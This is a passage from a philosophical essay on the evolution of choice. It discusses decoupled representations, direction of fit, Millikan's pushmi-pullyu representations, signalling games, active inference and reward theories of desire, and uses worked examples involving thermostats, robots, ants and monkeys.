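Whether these improvements are worth having depends partly on the environment. In what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, simple signals reliably correspond to the things that matter to an animal, so a detection system works well. In a translucent environment the correspondence is more complicated, because the same thing can produce many different signals. A hawk looks different in sunlight and in fog. Spurrett also speaks of opacity, which presumably means that an animal can detect no useful signal at all. Combining cues would not help there, because the animal would have none to combine.

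Other organisms often cause the translucency, for example through camouflage or false signals, in which case Sterelny calls the environment hostile. A mimic can exploit a detection system that relies on one cue by copying that cue, so combining cues makes deception harder. Browne compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma because every animal would benefit if all signals were honest, but each does best by deceiving others while they signal honestly. Deception is therefore likely to persist. However, Sterelny predicts that more elaborate control will evolve only if its benefits outweigh its disadvantages and natural selection has suitable variations to work on.

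Deception gives animals a good reason to combine cues, but it is less clear why it would lead to a wider range of responses. A warbler could become very good at recognising cuckoo eggs and still use that ability only to throw them out. Sterelny connects the two, according to the blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005). He grants that a state that relies on only one cue could in principle guide many behaviours, but thinks this is unlikely to evolve because a state with so many uses has to be reliable. That explains why a flexible state needs good evidence, but not why flexible states evolve.

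There may be a simpler reason that doesn't depend on deception. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, another blog post, argues that decisions based on representations can be more efficient than reflexes. For example, an animal that recognises ten kinds of object and has five needs may require fifty reflexes to respond properly to every combination. If it has separate states for objects and needs, it requires only fifteen states, plus some way of working out a response from any pair. That extra machinery may need considerable resources, but the advantage grows with every new kind of object the animal learns to recognise.

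### Papineau and Christensen

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, agrees that decoupling was a crucial stage in the evolution of minds, but doubts that having a range of responses is the right test for it. In one of Sterelny's examples, a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert. But if the monkey has separate states for a distant eagle, a closer one and one about to attack, each with its own response, it has made finer distinctions without decoupling anything.

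Sterelny was aware of this problem. He answers that the monkey's representation of a martial eagle as such is still not tied to any specific response. Papineau thinks this is fair, but he prefers a different test. He counts a representation as decoupled if it leads to different responses when it combines with different motivational states. For example, an animal's representation of a fruit tree might lead it to climb the tree when hungry and lie in its shade when hot.

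This test is harder to pass than it looks, because an animal might respond to a tree's shadow when hot and to its fruit when hungry without using a single representation of the tree. Frogs seem to work like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and damage to a frog's visual system can remove one of these abilities while leaving the others.

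Whether an animal has a decoupled representation can also depend on what it has learned. Suppose an animal presses a lever for food when a bell rings. If it has only learned to link the bell with pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned that pressing produces food, it will press only when hungry, and when thirsty it might respond to the same bell by pulling a chain for water. Only an animal that has learned what its responses produce can have a decoupled representation of the bell in Papineau's sense. Papineau argues that Sterelny is already committed to this kind of learning in rats, because Sterelny's explanation of some experiments makes the rats' learned responses depend on their drives. Decoupling would then be much more widespread than Sterelny thinks, since he suspects it may have begun with great apes keeping track of each other's minds.

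A critic could also raise the eagle objection against Papineau's test. An animal detects its own hunger, so it might have one state for "tree when hungry" and another for "tree when hot", each with its own response. The best evidence against this would be an animal that acquires a new need and immediately uses what it already knows about trees to meet it. An animal with a separate reflex for every combination would first have to acquire a new reflex.

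Sterelny and Papineau agree that a rat may learn that pressing a lever produces food, but that experiments have not shown it can use this knowledge for anything except pressing the lever. Papineau suggests that the rat perceives the bell, but that its knowledge of what the lever does may consist only in its tendency to press when hungry, so that knowledge cannot guide any other behaviour. This limit matters a great deal for choice because the job-seeker has to use her knowledge of what leads to what in new ways, for example when she learns that one of the jobs pays half as much as she thought.

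Christensen's criticism is more fundamental. In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* (2010), he claims that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, does not capture what is distinctive about belief-like states, and that, properly understood, it is found throughout multicellular animals. If worms and jellyfish have decoupled representations, then having them is very far from having beliefs. Christensen still thinks some of the theory's key ideas are broadly right, and he suggests ways to modify and expand it.

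Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny in a thesis. He describes Christensen as arguing that Sterelny's most complex control system appears as early as the nervous system, and replies that the evidence does not call for a major revision. But he concedes that Sterelny says too little about the stages between simple and complex control. He also accepts that much behaviour involves continuous coordination, in which it can be hard to say where input ends and output begins.

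That concession responds partly to criticism based on very simple organisms. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, argues that even these organisms do more than a detection system can. He says that organisms such as *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, and the water flea *Daphnia* typically move towards the best overall place for them, given several features of the environment that may conflict. If he is right, evolution may not have started from one cue and one response. The organisms' behaviour would be more like that of the robot with two errors, since both settle on one movement when several needs compete, and neither has to represent an outcome to do so.

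These disputes affect how many animals satisfy step 3, but not whether the step is correct. If Christensen is right, the step may exclude thermostats and a few reflexes but hardly any animal, and the argument's other steps will have to distinguish a job-seeker from a worm.

### Three meanings of "decoupled"

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, lists six relations that philosophers have meant by "decoupled". For choice, it helps to separate three meanings.

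Sterelny mainly uses "decoupled" to mean that a state is not tied to a particular response. He even says that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". *Decoupled Representation* disputes this with two cases. An animal might have many responses, each triggered by its own immediate cue, and no decoupled state. Another might use a long-term memory to decide between only two actions, and that memory could still be decoupled. This is a good objection to counting responses, because what matters is whether the state fixes the response by itself.

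A state may also be free of the present stimulus, so that an animal can represent a tree when none is in sight. This is one meaning of "stimulus independence", which Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, pairs with systematicity, the ability to combine representations in new ways. To illustrate why the pairing matters, Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, imagines an animal that could combine its representations freely but could represent only what it was currently perceiving. Its ability to combine them would be largely wasted. Stimulus independence is not enough for deliberation either, because an animal whose representations were triggered by a random internal process would only have a wandering mind.

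A representation that isn't tied to one response may still depend on a stimulus being present, and vice versa. The vervet may respond to an eagle in several ways but be unable to think about one that isn't there. If the woman who keeps walking around the spot where her sideboard used to be has an inner state that represents it, that state persists without the sideboard but produces only her curved walk.

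A state may also be available to many processes. Shea (2022) uses the example of his concept of Paris, which gives him access to other information, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. People can use concepts in this way to plan or work things out without a prompt from their surroundings. A state could be this widely available or merely not tied to any one response. A vervet's representation of an eagle, for example, might help it select between hiding and fighting but have no role in memory or planning.

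Step 3 requires representations that are not tied to a particular response, because a chooser must be able to represent an outcome and rank it below another without that representation causing any action. Stimulus independence belongs to step 2, which requires a chooser to represent outcomes that have not yet come about. Choice also requires the representations to be available to different processes, but two may be enough, one that ranks the outcomes and one that finds a way to reach the highest-ranked outcome. A creature that could only rank places to sleep and find its way to them would meet step 3, even if it could not remember or imagine those places for any other purpose.

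### When does a goal represent its outcome?

Sterelny's decoupled representations are descriptive, since they track how things are. To apply step 3 to goals, we need to know when a directive state, one that shapes what a system does, also represents the outcome it leads to. Papineau's definition of motivation does not settle this, because he calls a state motivational if its function is to produce some definite effect, such as food or warmth, and a state might do that without representing anything.

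Ward approaches the question through what William Ramsey, in 2007, called the job description challenge. Ramsey thought a theory should explain what a state does that makes it a representation before addressing what it represents. The explanation should roughly fit everyday examples such as maps and memories, without counting almost everything as a representation. Ramsey's main target was the "receptor", a state that some condition in the environment reliably activates. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but most people would not say that it represents them.

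Ward argues that the same challenge applies to directive states. Blueprints are directive representations, and so are the painted footprints that show travellers where to stand in an airport scanner. But some directive states do no more than reliably cause a specific behaviour. She calls these triggers and presents them as the directive counterpart of receptors. A nerve cell in the spinal cord, for example, can make a muscle contract without representing the command to contract. By these standards, the cockroach's response to a puff of air looks like a receptor connected to a trigger.

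Ward's solution borrows the idea of constancy from perception. A friend seems to stay the same size as she walks away, although her image on the retina shrinks. The visual system produces the same result from different stimuli. Ward looks for constancy in action, where a system reaches the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, for example, may produce a grasp with different combinations of fingers, from different starting positions and with adjustments for slippery objects. Similarly, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden.

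On her account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they support many other actions too. The state does not actually have to produce different behaviours. A brain state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would produce a grasp with other fingers after an injury.

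Ward compares her account with one that Carolyn Price published in 2001, which she thinks has more than one reading. On one reading, a system represents goals if its movements serve different functions on different occasions. A person may raise her arm to wave or to shield her eyes, and only her goal explains why the movement was appropriate. The heart moves blood for the same purpose every time, so there is no goal to represent. Ward objects that this reading ignores how the system works inside. A bacterium's flagellum might carry it towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another, however simple the mechanism that drives it.

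On another reading, Price also requires different inner states to prompt the same movement when it serves different functions. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to a source of nectar. Depending on the wind, the same flying movements may take a bee to different places on different days, and a different dance prompts them each time. Ward agrees that the dance represents a goal, but for the opposite reason, that one dance can bring bees to the same place through whatever movements the wind requires. Price denies that a navigation system has to represent a goal if it always takes an animal back to its birthplace to mate, because the system's purpose never changes. But Ward thinks that if one state gets the animal home by making it swim in water and fly in air, that state may well represent the destination.

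Ward seems right about the navigation system, because it is hard to see why a state should become a representation only when the animal acquires other goals. But Price's emphasis on several states is useful for understanding choice, because an animal with only one goal has nothing to rank.

The most difficult objection to Ward's account is about what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two behaviours, it has several ways to circulate blood and passes the test. Ward suggests two replies. One is that scientists rarely need such fine distinctions to explain what the heart does, but then whether something represents depends on what somebody wants to explain. The other is to count behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. She admits that this needs more work and could be circular. She adds that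 theories of perception have the same problem, since someone could count a view from a millimetre further away as a new stimulus.

Another objection comes from philosophers who model communication as a game between a sender and a receiver. They often say that a signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a report if the receiver responds differently in different situations. That seems to reverse Ward's test. She replies that this distinction only classifies signals already assumed to be representations. If a fixed response were enough to make something a representation, the heart, which her test excludes, would count as representing. But the two views may be compatible if the fixed response is something like "get to the nectar", which a bee can do through many different movements.

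Ward accepts that her account would exclude many of the motor commands and goals that neuroscientists currently say the brain represents. She sees this as an advantage, because surveys suggest that researchers are unsure when to call brain activity a representation. That uncertainty is a reason to want a clearer standard, but it does not show that hers is right.

### Controllers with more than one means

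An ordinary thermostat fairly clearly fails Ward's test. The proportional thermostat set to 20 degrees kept a room at 19 when it was 9 degrees outside. Its setting makes a specific contribution to the temperature, because turning it up to 21 would bring the room to about 19.9. But the thermostat can do this only by running the heater, and running it at 1 kilowatt instead of 3 is the same behaviour at a different strength, much like a slower heartbeat. If varying the strength were enough to pass, we would also have to say that the heart represents. Ward reaches the same verdict on Watt's governor, since its arms can open the valve only by moving the linkage.

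The result changes if the thermostat has several ways to control the temperature. Suppose its setting can lead it to run a heater, close the windows or turn on an air conditioner, depending on the conditions. If the heater breaks on a cold day, the thermostat closes the windows. The setting still makes a specific contribution to the temperature, and it can now do so through different kinds of behaviour, so this thermostat passes. On Ward's account, its setting represents the room being at 20 degrees.

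However, whether a device passes depends on its wiring. An engineer could build one that behaves exactly the same way but has a separate setting for each appliance, all of them at 20. None of those settings could work through more than one appliance, so none would pass. Turning up the heater's setting would not affect the windows or air conditioner, whereas turning up a shared setting would affect all three. A realist about preference needs this kind of inner difference.

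The two-error robot is harder to judge. When its battery error is larger than its temperature error, it drives to the charging station from wherever it is, turning left on one occasion and right on another. This looks similar to the bees, who reach the nectar through different movements. But the size of the battery error makes no specific contribution to where the robot goes. If its temperature error is 3, a battery error of 4 or 5 sends it to the charging station, while a battery error of 2 sends it to the heat lamp. The error acts as a switch between the two destinations, and the steering system produces the movements. If we take a full battery as the outcome instead, the robot has only one way to achieve it, which is to drive to the one station. So the battery error probably fails the test on either description.

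The designer could change this by adding a solar panel that the robot unfolds when something blocks its way to the station. The reference value for the battery would then be a better candidate than the error, because the robot could reach it by either method, and lowering it from 100 to 80 per cent would leave the battery less full. If the robot also had two ways to get warm, both of its reference values could pass Ward's test. Either one could also lose to the other and so lead to no action for a while.

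With only a few extra parts, such a robot would meet most of step 3's requirements. But it would decide between its needs by comparing how cold it is with how much charge it has lost. If it were told that both sources of power could now add only 5 per cent to its battery, neither its errors nor its priorities would change. Like the thermostat, it also could not consider another value, such as an 80 per cent charge, without making that value its new target.

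## Representations not tied to belief or to desire

Adding a solar panel meant that the robot's reference value could guide several behaviours, but the value still serves only as the target. Step 4 excludes states like this because a chooser must be able to represent an outcome without believing that it holds or being directed to bring it about. How much this step demands depends on what separates belief from desire, which philosophers usually explain by direction of fit.

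### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in 1957. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists have "butter" on them, but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct the mistake in his record by changing the word, but the shopper can't correct his mistake that way, because it is in what he bought.

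A belief is like the detective's record, and a desire or intention is like the shopper's list. John Searle, who popularised the term "direction of fit", wrote that a belief has a responsibility to match the world, whereas an unfulfilled desire is in a sense the world's fault. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, calls this a "no theory" theory, because Searle treats the idea as basic and never explains what kind of responsibility he means. Mark Platts wrote that the world should, "crudely", be changed to fit our desires. Frost thinks this qualification is hard to avoid, because there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit somebody's desire to commit murder out of curiosity.

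In 1994 Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in what beliefs and desires tend to do. When someone seems to perceive that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, but a desire that p tends to last and to dispose her to bring p about. For example, someone who sees that the bath is empty stops believing it is full, but if she wants it full, she turns on the taps.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe people who don't follow this pattern. Fred remains sure that it will not rain while he watches black clouds approach and admits that it looks like rain. By Smith's test, his belief starts to look like a wish. Sue stops wanting her American football team to win once it starts losing. Her desire changes to fit the facts, as a belief should. Frost adds the example of wanting a car to be red now, a desire that tends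 to vanish when the person sees that it isn't.

Sobel and Copp's more serious objection is about the word "perception" in Smith's test. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on the road on a hot day still believes that the road is dry. The appearance would change her mind only if she took it to be accurate, and that would already be a belief. So Smith's test either gives the wrong answer about the driver or uses belief to define belief. They also consider allowing any state with the content that p is not so, but that fails too, because someone who becomes content with never having seen Paris may lose her desire to see it.

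The charge of circularity assumes that Smith wanted to define belief and desire. Lloyd Humberstone thought that he clearly did not, while Sobel and Copp think that he did. Humberstone's own account, from 1992, relies on people's intentions about their attitudes. As Frost presents it, someone who believes that p intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who wants p intends that p should come about, given that she wants it:

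Belief: Intend (not believing p, given that p is false)

Desire: Intend (p, given wanting p)

The second line is too strong, because a man who is trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette without intending to have one. Humberstone accepted that "intend" was the wrong word, but Frost complains that he did not supply the right one. The account also explains direction of fit through intentions, which already have a direction of fit. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, thinks Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to Smith's and prefers an account based on norms. Sobel and Copp are sceptical of accounts based on norms as well. If beliefs ought to match the world and desires need not, there should be a prior difference between them that explains why.

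None of this weakens step 4 much. Sobel and Copp still think that beliefs and desires differ in what they do, for instance in how they enter into reasoning, but they expect a cluster of differences instead of a single test. The swimmer who believes that the pool is full and the gardener who wants it to be full use their representations differently, even if nobody can define the difference in a sentence. "Direction of fit" can serve as a label for these different roles.

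### An ant and a corpse

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines the roles by function. Roughly, the function of a type of thing is whatever it has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced. It may fail to do this most of the time. The eyeblink reflex, for example, usually fires when nothing is about to hit the eye, but it has survived because it protects the eye on the few occasions when something is.

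On Millikan's account, a representation is directive if one of its functions is to guide the system that uses it into making its content true. It is descriptive if its content has to be true for the system's response to work in the normal way. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard can help someone stay dry in the normal way only if one is there. The account also correctly counts Fred's belief that it will not rain as descriptive, because leaving his coat at home on the strength of that belief serves him well only if it stays dry, however stubborn he is. Desires are harder to fit in. Millikan accepts that a desire for rain tomorrow has no normal way of producing rain, so she has to appeal to the general job of the system that makes and uses desires.

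A single state can be both descriptive and directive. The ant that carries out whatever smells of oleic acid has such a state. The state is descriptive, with a content like "this is a corpse", because the response it drives helps the colony only if the thing the ant has picked up is a corpse. It is also directive, because it has the function of getting the corpse out of the nest. If someone dabs the acid on a scrap of paper, the state misrepresents the paper as a corpse and directs the ant to remove it, which does the colony no good.

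Millikan named such states after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. She argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than a belief joined to a desire. Beliefs and desires are useless to an animal unless it can combine them, which requires some ability to reason about what to do. The ant doesn't need that ability, but without separate beliefs and desires it also cannot use its information about the corpse to avoid that part of the nest, or want a clean nest when it smells nothing.

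The two contents of a pushmi-pullyu representation can differ. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both "here's food" and "come and eat". Millikan's honeybee example is more complicated. There is evidence that a bee following a dance marks the nectar on an inner map. The bee also ignores a dance that would send it to where it knows there is a large body of water, so it apparently checks the report before following the command. Millikan still counts the mark on the map as a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee uses it only to fly to the nectar and collect it.

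Millikan suspects that human intentions are also of this type. If someone intends to leave at six, the intention gets her out of the door, and she can also treat it as a fact about the future when she plans her evening. Storing the same information in two separate states would be wasteful. If Millikan is right, a person must compare her options before she forms an intention, using states of some other kind. If she compared them by intending each one, then someone with time only to fill the pool or to mow the lawn would expect to do both.

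### When a signal is both a report and a command

The two roles can easily coincide, as they do in a signalling game, a kind of model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the world, and a receiver observes only the sender's signal. Suppose food is on the left or the right, with equal probability. The sender lights a red or a green lamp, and the receiver goes left or right. Both score 1 if the receiver finds the food and 0 if not.

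If the receiver ignores the lamp, the players average 0.5. If the sender lights red for food on the left and green for food on the right, and the receiver goes left on red and right on green, they always score 1. In that case, red raises the probability that the food is on the left from 0.5 to 1, which is

log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

of information about the world. It also raises the probability that the receiver will go left from 0.5 to 1, which is 1 bit of information about the act. "The food is on the left" and "go left" are equally good translations of red. More lamps would not help. With ten places and ten colours, each colour would carry about 3.3 bits about the place and 3.3 bits about the act.

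To separate the roles, we have to vary something else, such as what the receiver needs. Suppose there is always water on the side opposite the food, and the receiver is as likely to be thirsty as hungry. A hungry receiver goes left on red, and a thirsty one goes right. Red now works as a report because it still carries 1 bit about where the food is, but an observer who sees only the lamp can't predict which way the receiver will go.

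More variety in the situations the sender observes has the opposite effect. Suppose the receiver always has the same needs, but there are four equally likely situations: food on the left, food on the right, a hawk on the left or a hawk on the right. The sender lights red if there is food on the left or a hawk on the right. Red determines what the receiver will do but supplies only one of the two bits needed to identify the situation, so it works more like the command "go left".

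The probabilities alone do not rule out the view that red is still a command in the game with thirst ("go left if hungry and right if thirsty") and still a report in the game with hawks ("there is food on the left or a hawk on the right"). But the receiver that may be thirsty has to combine the lamp's colour with a second inner state that registers its need, and this makes a difference when its needs change. Suppose it starts to need salt and already knows that salt lies next to food. It can work out that it should go left if it stores red as "food on the left", but not if it stores only the two conditional commands, because neither covers salt.

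Even in the more elaborate games, the players cannot merely suppose something. If the sender lit the red lamp just to consider what would follow from there being food on the left, the receiver would set off. The players would need a further signal to show that red was only a supposition.

### Fused states, separate stores and shared contents

An animal or machine could organise its information in three ways. The ant has fused states, each of which both represents how things are and directs behaviour. Another system might have separate stores for facts and goals, and a procedure that uses both to work out what to do. In that system, a representation of the pool being full could only be a belief or a desire, depending on which store it was in. The most flexible system has shared contents, so it can believe, want or merely suppose the same representation of a full pool. *Teleosemantics* (2016),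 a book chapter on theories that explain representation by function, notes that conjectures and imaginings can be true or false even though nobody accepts them as saying how things are.

Separate stores of facts and goals save space, just as fifteen states could replace fifty reflexes, but only if the machinery that combines them is small enough. With 10 facts and 8 goals, a fused system may need up to 10 × 8 = 80 links, while separate stores need 10 + 8 = 18 states. If each link or state takes up one unit of space, separate stores save space when the machinery takes up less than 62 units. With 2 facts and 2 goals, both systems need 4 units before the machinery is counted, so separate stores save no space. The ant may be in roughly this position.

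The saving can also be smaller than it looks. If most of the 80 pairs call for no response, the fused system can leave them out. The saving also depends on the machinery using general rules, such as "go to where the wanted thing is", that cover many pairs at once. If every pair needs its own instruction, the machinery has to contain the same 80 links.

Sharing contents between facts and goals saves less. If 6 of the 8 goals are also among the 10 facts the system can represent, it needs 12 contents instead of 18, plus a way to mark the role of each. It also risks mistaking a supposition for a belief. So storage can explain why an animal would separate facts from goals, but not why it would suppose anything.

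The freedom to change roles is different from the freedom to feed many behaviours, and a representation can have one without the other:

| | Role fixed | Role can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Tied to one behaviour** | The ant's state, which always reports a corpse and directs its removal | Possibly the imagery of a movement, such as a grasp |
| **Not tied to one behaviour** | A belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard | The thought that the pool is full, which someone can believe, want or suppose |

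The ant's state belongs on the left even though it has both directions of fit, because it always has both. Directive states can also be in the lower left. In Ward's example of someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner, the intention can lead to a shop or to the garden, but it always works towards getting the ingredient. (If Millikan is right about intentions, it will also work as a prediction, but that role is equally fixed.)

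The upper right cell is the hardest to fill. Millikan cites evidence from Marc Jeannerod that imagining a movement and performing it use some of the same brain areas. Jeannerod suggested that people imagine a movement without making it by inhibiting the normal connections to the motor pathways. If so, the same state can either produce a grasp or merely represent it, although that grasp is the only behaviour it can produce. Millikan also mentions cells in the monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do the same. But shared brain areas do not prove that the same state is involved in both cases, so the example is only a candidate.

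### Does ranking require supposition?

The case that choosing requires representations not tied to belief or desire starts with a woman who has one free afternoon and could either fill the pool or mow the lawn. She can suppose that the pool is full and work out that her children will swim and her water bill will rise. Then she can suppose that the lawn is mown and work out what follows from that. A system with separate stores for beliefs and desires seems unable to do this.

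However, separate stores can do more than this suggests. Suppose she believes "if I fill the pool, the children will swim" and "if I mow the lawn, the garden will be tidy". Her store of goals gives swimming children a strength of 5 and a tidy garden a strength of 3. A simple procedure can match each goal to a belief, compare the strengths and select filling the pool. She believes both conditionals outright and has both goals the whole time, so she never has to suppose anything. She can't satisfy both goals, but as Sobel and Copp point out, people often knowingly have conflicting desires without either desire eliminating the other.

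One could reply that her first conditional contains "the children will swim", which she doesn't believe outright, and that the procedure has to recognise the same outcome in her store of goals. So one content already appears in two roles, and in one of them she neither believes nor wants it. This is a fair point if the conditionals are stored as sentences, but a table that lists each action with its result would do the same job, and it would be a stretch to say that listing a result amounts to supposing it.

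New outcomes are a more serious difficulty for separate stores. If someone offers the job-seeker a post in a town she has never thought about, her store of goals has no strength for living there. She has to work out what living there would involve from what she knows (it is by the sea, the commute is short, her sister will be four hours away) and then evaluate it. While she does this, she represents living in the town as neither a fact nor a goal. So separate stores are enough to rank familiar outcomes, but ranking an unfamiliar one seems to require something like supposition. Step 4 is therefore too strong as it stands, but it is more plausible as a condition on being able to choose among outcomes that are new to the chooser.

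Millikan might object to any talk of shared contents, because she holds that "content is an aspect of attitude" and so denies that there can be content without an attitude. Her claim rules out contents that have no role at all, but supposing can be an attitude with its own function. If someone supposes that a bridge is closed and works out a detour, the supposition has served its function even if the bridge is open, so it is not descriptive by Millikan's definition. It is not directive either, because its function was never to get the bridge closed. Millikan would have to add a third role to her theory, but her claim about content allows this.

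In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga raises a deeper problem for theories like hers. He argues that if they treat simple representations as pushmi-pullyu states, they must treat all representations that way. If he is right, such theories cannot describe a system with separate stores. That would be a better reason to change the theories than to deny that people can wonder whether a bridge is closed.

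Some cognitive scientists also criticise the idea of separate stores. In standard models of learning from reward, the modeller first describes the possible situations and then attaches rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's goals also shape how it describes situations. If someone only wants to get to the park, she can treat every route as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations.

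Their example makes it plausible that descriptions depend on goals, but the walker still needs a store of facts. She can use her new distinction only if she knows which routes pass the café, and she must have kept that information while it made no difference to her goal. Their framework doesn't replace ranking either, because their definition of a goal includes a ranking.

### Active inference

A more radical proposal is that there are no separate desires because predictions fill their role. This is one way to read active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory. According to the theory, the brain predicts its sensory input and reduces any error, either by changing the prediction or by acting until the input matches it. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. The prediction is false at first, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction is true.

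Whether a prediction gives way depends on its precision, which is the weight it has relative to the evidence. In a simple case, the new estimate is a weighted average of the predicted value μ and the sensed value s:

estimate = (wₚμ + wₛs) / (wₚ + wₛ)

Suppose someone predicts that her room is at 20 degrees, but her senses indicate 16. If she weights the two equally, her estimate falls to 18. If she gives the prediction nine times the weight of the evidence, her estimate is (9 × 20 + 16) / 10 = 19.6. Most of the gap between her estimate and what she senses will then remain unless she lights a fire. A prediction weighted this heavily works much like the thermostat's reference value.

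This resembles Michael Smith's test but allows for degrees, so that a state is more like a desire the less it changes in response to evidence. It therefore has the same problem with Fred, who gives great weight to his prediction that it will not rain but isn't trying to keep the sky clear. A student may also be certain that she will fail an exam without setting out to fail it. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argued in 2020 that merging beliefs and desires into predictions leaves important parts of behaviour unexplained. Andy Clark is more optimistic that a mind built on predictions can have desires and make choices.

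Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied to this sort of worry in 2022 by distinguishing models of movement from models of decisions. A model of movement may need nothing that corresponds to a desire. A model of decisions, they argue, contains terms that do the job of desires, even though the mathematics treats them as probabilities. The agent has a distribution p over outcomes, which expresses what it prefers, and for each plan it has another distribution q, which expresses what it expects if it follows that plan. Part of the score for a plan is the divergence between the two:

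D = Σ q log₂(q / p)

Suppose the preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to a warm room and 0.1 to a cold one. If the agent lights the fire, it expects a warm room with probability 0.8, and D is about 0.06 bits. If it does nothing, it expects a warm room with probability 0.2, and D is about 1.97 bits. Lighting the fire has the smaller divergence, so it is the better plan. In full models, plans also score better for the information they would provide.

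During this calculation, the agent represents the results of two plans and has not yet adopted either. Its prediction that the room will be warm if it lights the fire is therefore much like a supposition. A critic could call the prediction an ordinary conditional belief, in which case the agent stores its conditional beliefs separately from its preferences. On either description, the predictions the agent compares are distinct from the preferences it uses to rank them. The arm-raising model merges the two roles, but it doesn't rank anything.

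### Desires as predictions of reward

Another theory identifies desires with a more specific kind of prediction. Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder proposed in 2014 that to desire something is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward when it arrives. "Reward" is a technical term for whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and the difference drives the learning. Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, argues instead that to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding.

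Pober gives two examples. Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters when he unwraps one years later, but it is far too sweet. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frogs' legs, but tries them to please her host and loves them. If the expected reward in Homer's system was 6 and the actual reward was 1, the learning signal is 1 − 6 = −5. If Marge's expected reward was 0 and her actual reward was 5, the signal is +5. On the original theory, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can explain Homer's case by saying that he wanted the taste he remembered and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge acquired her desire at dinner.

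Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire has to act before its object arrives, because it makes someone go and get the object, and the response to a received reward comes too late to do that. He describes an experiment in which monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the dopamine system in the midbrain became more active when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned the task, it became more active when the light came on and did not respond to the juice. Pober acknowledges that scientists disagree about whether these brain areas compute reward, but his argument depends mainly on the order of events.

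Arpaly and Schroeder considered this option and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies with a distinction from Bence Nanay between a representation's content and the way a system uses it. Someone may both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. She should give up the belief if she wakes up to grey skies, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should, other things being equal, use it to satisfy the desire. The content is the same in both cases. Schroeder's own view that the same mental capacities supply the contents of beliefs and desires is good support for the claim that they share contents.

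But it fits Pober's own theory less well. Homer's reward system predicted that the bar would be rewarding, whereas his desire was to eat it. The prediction was false, but he still got what he wanted. So the state has one content that can be true or false and a different one that can be satisfied, as the hen's call does. On this reading, Pober's desires look more like pushmi-pullyu representations than like contents that someone can believe, want or suppose.

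Such states could still be useful for choice, since a system can compare how much reward it expects from different things. But these predictions may not reflect what the person knows. Pober separates them from beliefs, and he cites evidence that addiction makes the reward system consistently predict too much reward from a drug. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that part of an addict's motivation is not desire, which they think reduces the blame she deserves. Pober counts that part as desire too, so on his view their argument fails. On either theory, an addict could be certain that the drug will disappoint her and still be motivated by the wrong prediction. The job-seeker, by contrast, changed her ranking as soon as she learned what the post really paid.

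The content of the prediction also matters. Pober holds that a monkey's desire for juice includes a link in its brain between the light and the juice. Without that link, the light could still have a high value and send the monkey to the lever, but nothing in the monkey would make its motivation a desire for juice.

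## Drives, action values and preferences

Without a link between the light and the juice, the monkey would have a push towards an action but no goal. Much animal behaviour may work like this, with the strongest of several competing pushes determining what the animal does. Under step 1 of the argument for a strict boundary, that would not be choice, because a chooser selects an option because of how its outcome ranks. But pushes of different strengths already form a kind of ranking, as the robot's two errors did, so it is not obvious what an animal would gain from a more elaborate system.

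### Sterelny on drives

Sterelny sharply distinguishes drives from preferences. A drive signals that something in the body has moved away from its proper level, sometimes through a feeling such as thirst, and pushes the animal towards a type of behaviour. A preference, in Sterelny's sense, represents a goal in the outside world, which a drive does not, and the animal can combine it with what it knows about the effects of its actions. A thirsty animal with only drives searches and drinks whatever water it finds, whereas one with preferences could aim for the pool behind the hill and work out how to get there.

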